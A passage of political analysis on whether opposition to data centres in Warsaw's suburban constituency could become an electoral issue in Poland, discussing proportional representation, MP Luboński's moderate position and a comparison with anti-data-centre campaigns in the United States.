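The residents have an opportunity because Piaseczno, Michałowice, Kajetany and Mory are all in the same parliamentary constituency, a ring of suburbs around Warsaw that elects 12 of the Sejm's 460 members. Candidates there compete for personal votes against others on their own party's list, so an MP could gain from supporting the residents even if the party didn't. But Poland shares out seats in proportion to votes, so a small swing that might decide a Senate race in Ohio would move at most one seat in this constituency. The issue would have to matter in many more places to affect who governs.

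No party in the Sejm seems to have made a moratorium its policy. Luboński has worked most visibly on the issue, and his position is moderate. He told Rzeczpospolita that a modern economy needs data centres, but nobody should pretend they are just office equipment, and that developers must consult local communities. His party entered government with Tusk in 2023, so he is an awkward critic of official policy rather than the leader of an opposition campaign.

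American Democrats could run against data centres because Trump had publicly taken the industry's side. Tusk's government has also backed the industry in Poland, with grants, tax relief and a bid for a gigafactory, so an opposition party could try a similar campaign in 2027. That party would have to explain how it would keep Poland from depending on foreign computing, which candidates in Michigan and Texas hardly had to do for their own country.
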